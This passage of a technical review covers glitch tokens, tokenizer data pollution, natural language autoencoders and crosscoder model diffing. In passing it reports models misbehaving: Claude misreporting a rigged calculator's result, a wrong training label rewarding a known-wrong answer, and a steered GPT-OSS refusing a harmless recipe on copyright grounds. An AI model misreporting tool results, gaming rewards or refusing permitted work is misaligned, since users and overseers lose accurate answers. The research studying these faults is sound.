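The high-norm tokens in vision transformers acquire their unusual activations inside the network. Language models can have a fault earlier, in the embeddings. A language model has one embedding for each vocabulary entry, and training barely changes some of them.

### Strange strings near the centre

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, grouped the embeddings of the 50,257 tokens that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 share, to see whether tokens with related meanings lie close together. Many of the groups did contain related tokens. To characterise each group, they looked up the token nearest its centre, but kept getting the same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", where any opening space is part of the token. These strings were unrelated to the groups and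 usually didn't belong to them.

Many of the strings were among the tokens whose embeddings were closest to the average of all 50,257. The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that the strings' embeddings had the smallest norms.

This position alone doesn't prove a fault. A reader commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* attributed it to hubness, the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional data to be near neighbours of many others. The models' behaviour was stronger evidence. Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand suspicious ones in lists of 50. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of them. About 241 of these were word fragments that it completed, such as "bsite", which became "website".

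The other 133 or so tokens produced stranger results. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". The GPT-3 model claimed not to have heard, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. It sometimes answered "You are a banana" when asked to repeat " guiActiveUn".

### How a token goes untrained

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a different collection of text. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The two tokens in each merged pair also stay in the vocabulary.

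Suppose the tokenizer trains on text that contains "zog" five times, "cow" three times and "cat" twice, and the vocabulary has room for four new tokens. The model then trains on other text, which contains "cow" 300 times and "cat" 200 times but never "zog".

```
new token   pairs in tokenizer's text   uses in model's text
zo                     5                         0
zog                    5                         0
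co                     3                         0
cow                    3                       300
```

The token "zog" never appears in the model's training data because the tokenizer was built from different text. The token "co" never appears either, because the tokenizer always encodes "cow" as a single token. The word "cat" has no token of its own, although it appears 200 times.

An embedding starts as a list of random numbers. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text, so the embeddings of "zog" and "co" stay close to their starting values. The later layers never learn to interpret those values. The model also can't use the spelling, because it receives "zog" as a single token, not as three letters.

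Readers traced several of the GPT strings to a list of the most active members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. Some members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so their usernames were frequent enough to become tokens, but OpenAI probably filtered out most of those comments before training the models. Other strings appear to come from online shops and game logs.

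### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) automated the search for unlearned tokens. Their method depends on whether the model uses the same embedding table to read and predict tokens or a separate table for each.

When a model has separate tables for input and output embeddings, researchers rank tokens by the norm of their input embeddings. Many developers use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. If that number is 0.9999, an embedding that gets no other updates shrinks to 0.7% of its original size after 50,000 steps. An unusually small norm therefore suggests that the model rarely saw the token. This indicator depends on the training settings, and it did not work for an early version of the open model OLMo, whose developers had not applied weight decay.

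With a shared table, every embedding changes at every step, because training lowers the score of every wrong token. Tokens that are never the right prediction move in a common direction. Land and Bartolo find this direction by averaging the output weights of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders. They then measure how far each token's output weights are from this average, using 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance. A small distance means the token resembles the unused ones. For example, if the average is (3, 4), a token at (6, 8) has a distance of 0 and one at (4, −3) has a distance of 1.

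The ranking doesn't give a cutoff for under-trained tokens, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They count a token as under-trained if its predicted probability never reaches 1%.

They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, whose developers supplied token counts from the training data. The indicators correlated strongly with how often the model had seen each token, even for common tokens. Prompting the model with all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the top 2% confirmed 175, so it missed few. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) uses the same signal to estimate how much training a model's 256 single-byte tokens received. Models depend on these tokens to represent scripts that their vocabulary doesn't cover.

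### The effect of reusing a tokenizer

Land and Bartolo examined 24 models and found under-trained tokens in all of them, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The table shows some of the differences.

| Model | Origin of tokenizer | Vocabulary | Under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 50,277 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 0.35% |
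| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 50,257 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 128,256 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 151,646 | 1.62% |

The first four rows are the best evidence for the mismatch explanation. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but trained on different text, and it had about 18 times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX. GPT-J had three times as many as GPT-2 XL, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which the test did not confirm in GPT-2. These models also differ in other ways, but both comparisons support the explanation.

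The number of unlearned tokens depends on more than the vocabulary. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed cases and Gemma 7B only 800, although both use the same vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The figure for Qwen is probably too low, because the model failed on 83% of the tokens tested, which suggests that many more unlearned tokens lay beyond the 2% cutoff.

The lists also exposed mistakes in how developers had prepared the text. Yi 9B had tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", perhaps because a program had mishandled the line break code "\n" and left the "n" attached to the next word. The developers of StarCoder2 published their tokenizer's data, so Land and Bartolo could trace individual tokens to their source. Several tokens came from one document with an extremely long variable name, and several Swiss German tokens came from a list of Wordle answers. In Cohere's Command R models,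 more than 1,400 emoji tokens were unreachable, so the tokenizer never produced them from any text.

### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

A string needs to be frequent to become a token, so a vocabulary can also reveal data bias. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label every GPT-4o token with more than two Chinese characters. The experts classified 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 from online gambling and 219 from adult content. GPT-4's older vocabulary had none. When the researchers used a language model to label other vocabularies, the polluted share was 1.0% for Qwen and 0.17% for DeepSeek-V3.

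GPT-4o repeated 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens correctly but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens, repeated them all. GPT-4o's failures therefore probably come from the tokens rather than from refusals to repeat obscene phrases.

Zhang and colleagues then estimated how much spam the underlying text contained. BPE generally adds frequent tokens first, so a token's position i in the vocabulary indicates its frequency F. They built tokenizers from public collections, counted the tokens and fitted the curve

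F(i) = eᵃ × iᵇ

where a and b are fitted constants and b is negative. If b were −1, the token at position 200,000 would be half as frequent as the one at position 100,000. For the Chinese part of mC4, a public collection of web pages, this method estimated that 3.13% of the text was polluted. The true figure was 2.14%, so the estimate was nearly half as large again.

For GPT-4o, they started from the name of an adult film actress, which has its own token at position 185,946. They estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. They then added such pages to the Pile, a public text collection, at the same rate and built a tokenizer from the mixture, in which the name was at position 181,497. This shows that 0.5% is plausible, but the Pile is mostly English, and a different mix of text could put the name at the same position with another rate.

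The paper also reports that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". This is misleading because the paper's formula multiplies each token's frequency by its length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

### What a vocabulary can show about training data

These estimates describe the text used to build the tokenizer. OpenAI may have removed the spam before training the model, which would explain why GPT-4o can't repeat many of the phrases. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the spam was in the first stage of training but not in later ones. They found one gambling phrase 67 times at the top and bottom of an otherwise ordinary news page in mC4, so a filter that judges whole pages could easily miss such text. The vocabulary would be the same under both explanations, so it can't show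 which is correct.

Researchers have to examine the model's weights or behaviour to learn about its own training data. GPT-4o correctly explained 43.7% of the polluted tokens and 88.0% of normal ones. It receives tokens instead of characters, so it can't work out a token's meaning from its spelling and probably saw some of these phrases in training.

Researchers can inspect the embeddings too, because gpt-oss has open weights and a tokenizer that, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, extends GPT-4o's. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses these weights and the models' answers to argue that GPT-5 was trained on phrases from adult websites. One reader objected that an embedding's norm isn't conclusive on its own, because many things affect it.

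*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of unwanted words among the dominant patterns in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B. This suggests that these words appeared often in the training data, unlike under-trained tokens, which appeared too rarely.

A vocabulary without spam can still come from polluted data, because a tokenizer with few long Chinese tokens can include only a few spam phrases among them. Llama 3 had only about 100 such tokens, and 6 were polluted.

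### Current models

GPT-5 kept GPT-4o's vocabulary, and GPT-6 probably did too. Willison (2026) relays an experiment in which GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models gave matching token counts on all 31 test texts, although OpenAI has not confirmed that they share a tokenizer. The matching counts don't show whether GPT-6 still fails to repeat the polluted tokens, since more training could have fixed that.

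The older findings may no longer apply to Claude. Land and Bartolo confirmed some problem tokens in Claude 2.1, but none of them worked on Claude 3, and Anthropic changed the tokenizer again with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. A reported glitch in Claude Opus 5 has a different cause. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes the model responding strangely to a message that refers to text below but doesn't include any, apparently because the model fills in the missing text itself.

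The evidence is more direct for open-weight models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten of them, including Qwen3.8-27B, two Gemma 4 models and GLM-4.7-Flash, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Each model failed at least one of these tasks for between 11.9% and 19.5% of its tokens. These figures aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, because a model can use a word correctly and still misspell it. But some failures affect meaning. One model described "fort awesome" as an icon library and "fortawesome", which is a single token, as a game about building forts.

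### Repairs

The most obvious repair is to delete the merge rule that creates a bad token, so that the tokenizer splits the string into shorter tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed 40.7% of the failing tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, and the total number of failures rose. For example, without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure".

GlitchPatch keeps the rules and replaces only the bad token, after searching for the split that the model handles best. Tang and colleagues compared it with three repairs that work inside the model. One of these, GlitchEdit, comes from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* by Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), who reported their findings to nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Another comes from *GlitchCleaner* by Fan, Li and Li (2026). The table shows the average share of failing tokens that each method fixed.

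| Method | What it changes | Tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations while the model runs | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds small trained branches to the model | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | Splits the token into shorter ones | 85.1% |

In their own tests, Fan and colleagues measured an average repair rate of 86.9%, so the results depend on the models and tasks. The comparison may also favour GlitchPatch, because splitting any string into shorter pieces makes it easier to spell and count, even if its original token was well trained. In five models, GlitchPatch raised accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8% on tasks containing the failing tokens, such as answering questions and completing code. It can't help with tokens that have no usable split, which were 5% of the failures in Qwen3.8-27B.

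Developers can avoid much of the problem when they build a tokenizer. Land and Bartolo recommend building it from text that represents the model's training data and processing both the same way. For code models, *From Where Words Come* (2026) recommends limiting the influence of large repositories, since variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2. Land and Bartolo also advise converting every token to text and back to find unreachable tokens, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small training run, when the vocabulary is still easy to change.

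## Claude answering English prompts in Russian

A language model can also learn strange habits from faulty training examples. Early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers found a likely cause by turning the model's activations into written descriptions.

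### References to Russian before "vodka"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes one of these prompts, a distressed 3 a.m. message that begins "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka". An early version of the model answered it in Russian. The obvious explanation is that the model associated vodka with Russia.

The researchers examined the prompt with a natural language autoencoder (NLA, called an activation oracle in the system card), which describes an activation in words. At "next", the sixth word, the description included "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", the description was of broken English, probably translated from Russian. An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next". In a model like Claude, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so "vodka", which comes later in the prompt, can't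 have caused any of this.

When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also studied five conversations in which it had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They used the NLA to generate a description for every token and searched the descriptions for names of languages. In each conversation, the descriptions named the language of the eventual answer well before the model wrote anything in it, and references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA's mentions of foreign languages were not just random. All five conversations contained a switch, so it would also have been useful to compare them with similar prompts that the model answered in English.

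The researchers suspected the fine-tuning data, which consists of prompts paired with good answers, because the references were persistent and often began before any plausible cue. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left its answer in Russian, training would reward the model for guessing a writer's native language from faint traces of translation and answering in that language. The researchers later found training data like this.

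*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, calls this data the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say only that it corroborated their hypothesis. They don't report how many faulty pairs there were, or whether a model trained without them stopped switching languages. The data is likely the cause, but no published experiment has tested this.

### From activation to text and back

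An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe the activation, which is inserted in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor reads the description and tries to reproduce the activation. It has only as many layers as the original model used to compute that activation, plus a small learned adjustment at the end.

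Let h be an activation, scaled to length 1, and let z be the verbalizer's description of it. Training minimises the average squared error of the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

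Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the average is (0.5, 0.5):

```
activation   error of average   reconstruction   its error
(1, 0)             0.50           (0.9, 0.3)        0.10
(0, 1)             0.50           (0.4, 0.8)        0.20
average            0.50                             0.15
```

The FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0.

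The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors earn higher rewards.

This loss does not require the descriptions to be readable or true, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. An untrained verbalizer also writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a later layer as an embedding. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce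 the activation from that answer.

The warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the reconstruction error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty limited how far the verbalizer moved from its warm-started version during this training. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

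They also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affected the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. At the end of the first line, the description already referred to a rabbit, the word with which the model usually ended the second. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference Δ between the two reconstructions to the model's activation:

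h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. A similar edit that removed "Russian" from the descriptions would test directly whether those activations caused the language switch.

### Writing 48 after computing 24

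Anthropic's researchers used the same tool on a fault they call answer thrashing. While calculating the area of a triangle during training, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly got 24, the correct answer, but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later attributed the error to a demon. Its final response derived 24 and then gave 48 as the answer.

The researchers suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer. They computed an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features influence one another and the output, and used it to trace the "48" back to a feature for saying 48. This feature was already active while the model read the problem. The NLA's description of a token in the problem included "the standard answer is 48". Both results suggest that the model recalled the answer, because it had not yet begun its written calculation.

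Anthropic states as fact that the training label for this problem was wrong, so the model had earned a higher reward for answering 48. For other problems, it reports only that thrashing "often" occurred where the label was wrong, without giving a count, and some cases may have had another cause. Even for the triangle problem, the causal link between the label and the thrashing is an inference. To test it, someone would have to correct the label, repeat the training and check whether the model still thrashed.

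SAE features for panic and frustration were also active in some of these episodes. They would have been poor indicators of wrong labels, because the panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress.

### Invented details and recurring themes

NLAs often make false claims about the text a model has read. In one example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but supplied the wrong names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

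The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had the same weakness. According to *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the NLA's claims were right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about particular people or things, and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur across neighbouring tokens, so they trust a recurring theme, such as "Russian", more than a detail that appears once.

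The point at which a description of the activations makes a claim also matters. In another test, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude reported that the calculator had returned 491. Descriptions of Claude's activations mentioned deception only from the point where it gave the false report. An attribution graph showed that Claude had worked out 491 before using the calculator and drew on that result when it answered. The researchers concluded that Claude had probably noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

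These accuracy figures cover only claims about the input text, which people can check. Nobody knows how often claims about a model's internal reasoning are true.

Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model, given only the NLAs' descriptions, answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, and chose the text's true continuation from ten options. Another judge then checked each claim in the descriptions against the text.

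| Model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions were useful even though most of their claims lacked support. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. For the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so the effect of training may depend on the model or on how researchers count claims.

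### Why a false description can still work

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "baking" when the activation represented dogs. The reconstructor could learn to turn "baking" into the dog activation, and the FVE would be high even though every description was false.

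*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by asking Claude for false statements during the warm start. After full training, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal warm start. Only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Its FVE may have stayed high partly because Claude usually quoted the text's last word correctly even when told to make everything else up. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67.

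Training did remove statements that didn't help with reconstruction. In another version, every warm-start description ended with a call to destroy Carthage. That sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning.

Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, rather than as evidence that the descriptions were good.

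Reconstruction error can also fail to reward a useful description. Lek and colleagues consider four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A description that rules out the last two activations cuts the possibilities in half, but the remaining pair still averages to (0, 0), so the best expected error for a reconstruction of length 1 stays at 2. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove the noise using the description. Ruling out two possibilities then makes the noise easier to remove. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims.

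### Guesses by the verbalizer

The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. In the vodka prompt, the activation at "next" might have represented only that the English was slightly unusual, and the verbalizer might have inferred from this that the writer was Russian.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in earlier methods. When the verbalizer had knowledge that the model under study lacked, its answers often came from that knowledge. For example, it might identify a person's name from the activation and then supply the person's country from its own knowledge.

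The SAE feature for Russia is important evidence against this explanation in Claude's case. An SAE computes its features with a much simpler operation than a language model uses, so it has less capacity to introduce a guess. Claude's eventual answer in Russian also fits the description.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can reveal a writer's native language. They used 849 English essays by people with nine first languages, and removed essays that revealed the answer. Qwen3-8B identified the language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essays. This suggests that a model can represent a writer's native language without being able to report it reliably. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it read the essays directly, so an NLA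 would have less room to improve its accuracy.

### Cost and longer training

Training an NLA requires reinforcement learning with two language models. For Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using the finished NLA also takes a lot of compute, because each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation requires generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical.

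To reduce the number of descriptions needed, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens and described each average once. With 64 tokens per average, the same conversation needs about 160 descriptions. Averaging made it harder to recover a secret word that was mainly detectable at one token. When a model had invented a result, averaging made this easier to detect as long as the average didn't extend beyond the invented passage, because the signal was present throughout that passage. A persistent theme like "Russian" should also survive averaging fairly well.

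They also reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded accurate claims and penalised inaccurate ones. When they applied this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. More training on reconstruction did not always help either. Reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem or when a text was written.

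NLAs have nevertheless become a common tool for checking models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested them on a model with a planted objective, a kind of test that a later section covers.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI traced another odd habit to its source without looking inside the model. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

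ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

This pointed to the training for the Nerdy personality. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

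The habit also spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. As mentions of goblins and gremlins increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI found many examples containing these words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Reusing a model's answers as training data can reinforce such a habit, because each round gives the next model more examples to copy.

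OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained entirely after these changes. The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creature words themselves or the playful style that came with them. Rescoring the answers with only the creature words removed would help separate the two.

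OpenAI needed only the outputs because the habit consisted of particular words it could count, most of which came from one identifiable setting. It also had several scored answers to the same task, so it could see directly which ones the reward favoured.

A change of language is just as easy to detect in an output, so Anthropic could have searched its data for answers in a different language from their prompts. But that search would also have returned legitimate examples, such as translation requests. The outputs alone didn't show which feature of an English prompt triggered the switch, and in the published example, vodka looked like the trigger but wasn't. The activation descriptions gave the researchers a more specific fault to look for, English prompts that someone had translated from the language of the answer.

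## Differences between Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Anthropic's researchers used descriptions of activations to explain a fault they had already noticed. An engineer who replaces one language model with another also needs to find differences that nobody has noticed yet. Model diffing compares two models to find such differences. Researchers who diffed models' internals had mostly compared a model with its own fine-tuned version, but *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied the method to models with different architectures.

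### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with one dictionary for two models. Like the shared dictionary for vision models described earlier, it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder averages the two encoders' outputs, keeps only the strongest entries (about 200 of 131,072) and rebuilds both models' activations from them.

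Each feature therefore has two decoder vectors, d_A and d_B, which are the directions it adds to the activations of models A and B. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

If d_A is (3, 4) and d_B is (0.6, 0.8), the lengths are 5 and 1, so R is 5/6, or about 0.83. A feature that contributes equally to both models scores 0.5, and one that contributes only to A scores 1.

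The standard crosscoder favours features with R near 0.5, because training minimises the two models' total error. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. A feature that reduces each model's error by 3 lowers the total by 6, so training selects it over one that reduces only one model's error by 5. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average R of 0.89. At that value, Qwen's vector is still about an eighth as long as Llama's.

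### Features reserved for each model

Their alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), divides the dictionary before training. In the main experiments, 5% of the features (about 6,550) belonged to each model and the remaining 90% were shared. The training loss is

L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + αL_aux

where x_A is a list of activations from model A and x̂_A is its reconstruction, which can use only A's reserved features and the shared ones. The same applies to B. The last term, with α set to 0.03, brings unused features back into use. Because d_B is exactly zero for A's reserved features, errors in rebuilding B can't push them towards shared concepts. R is then 1 by design, so it is no longer evidence that a feature really belongs to one model.

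Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial data with known answers. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions and made 102 of them exclusive to one of two imaginary models. They then transformed the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. The DFC recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than two other crosscoder designs, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, as it probably is for real models. Every design learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the DFC. However, the DFC usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in the reserved space or features that matched no concept.

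The researchers then compared two pairs of real models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each comparison, they trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations.

The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match their activations. For example, "1989" may be a single token in one model but two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. A program extends the shorter piece until both cover the same text, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. This worked for more than 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts. The researchers also excluded activation vectors with norms more than twice the median. Some of Qwen's vectors had norms ten times the median, especially at the first token, and resembled the high-norm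 tokens in vision transformers.

To check that the shared features represented the same concepts in both models, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. They translated it into a direction for Qwen using the ten shared features most similar to it. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic too.

### Testing whether a feature is exclusive

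Real models come with no list of true differences, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score:

1. Train a separate linear map, without the crosscoder, to convert one model's activations into the other's.
2. Use this map to translate a feature's decoder vector for the other model.
3. Steer both models by adding the original vector to one and the translated vector to the other while they answer open questions such as "What's on your mind?".
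4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. Many more of the DFC's reserved features scored 5 than did the standard crosscoder's most one-sided features. Shared features scored about the same in both designs.

However, a high score can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama feature made the model talk about floating islands, but the translated vector made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". The feature received the maximum score, although Qwen may still have a concept of floating islands. A random sample of other features with the maximum score included features for hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and error messages in Qwen.

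Most of the reserved features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, about 9,300 were interpretable, and Claude flagged 602 of these as potentially important based on their descriptions. Most of the flagged features concerned violence, sexual content, hacking and other general safety topics. For example, both models had reserved features for attempts to bypass safety rules, but they refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to list possible differences, which an engineer then tests.

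### China, the United States and copyright

For the main test, the researchers steered one feature at a time:

x′ = x + α s d

Here d is the feature's decoder vector and s is the feature's highest activation in the data. An α of 1 therefore adds the feature at that maximum, and a negative α pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

The most consistent finding was a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The feature is named for its effect when steered, although it is most active on text about dissent, persecution and human rights in China. When asked about the significance of 4 June 1989, the unsteered model declined to answer. Steered at an α of −1.5, it described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian deaths. At +2, it defended the government's policies as a way of maintaining stability.

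Smaller changes also worked. At +0.5, an answer about Taiwan's status stated only Beijing's position instead of describing competing positions. Across 30 questions on sensitive topics, positive steering increased agreement with the Chinese government's positions and negative steering reduced it, while the answers stayed coherent. Steering had almost no effect in Llama. Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries.

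In Llama, the researchers found a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, the unsteered model suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. When steered at +0.5, it named the United States as a leader in economic power, innovation, human rights and other areas. Negative steering had no clear effect. This example shows only that Llama can produce exceptionalist answers when steered, whereas the Qwen feature affects answers that were already one-sided or missing without steering.

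The researchers checked whether these were general features for propaganda or national pride by steering them on questions about other countries. Qwen began to mention the Communist Party, and Llama described the United States when asked to describe Italy. But the published Llama examples use an α of 4 to 10, far above the natural maximum, and steering this strong could override almost any answer.

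The comparison with GPT-OSS revealed an unexpected feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. With positive steering, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. With strong negative steering, it tried to write song lyrics it would normally refuse to reproduce, but the Taylor Swift lyrics it wrote were invented, and its answers became much less coherent. The researchers also found a feature that made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT, and another Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model.

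The political features did not appear in every training run. The table shows which ones the researchers found with the standard crosscoder and with DFCs that reserved different shares of their dictionary for each model.

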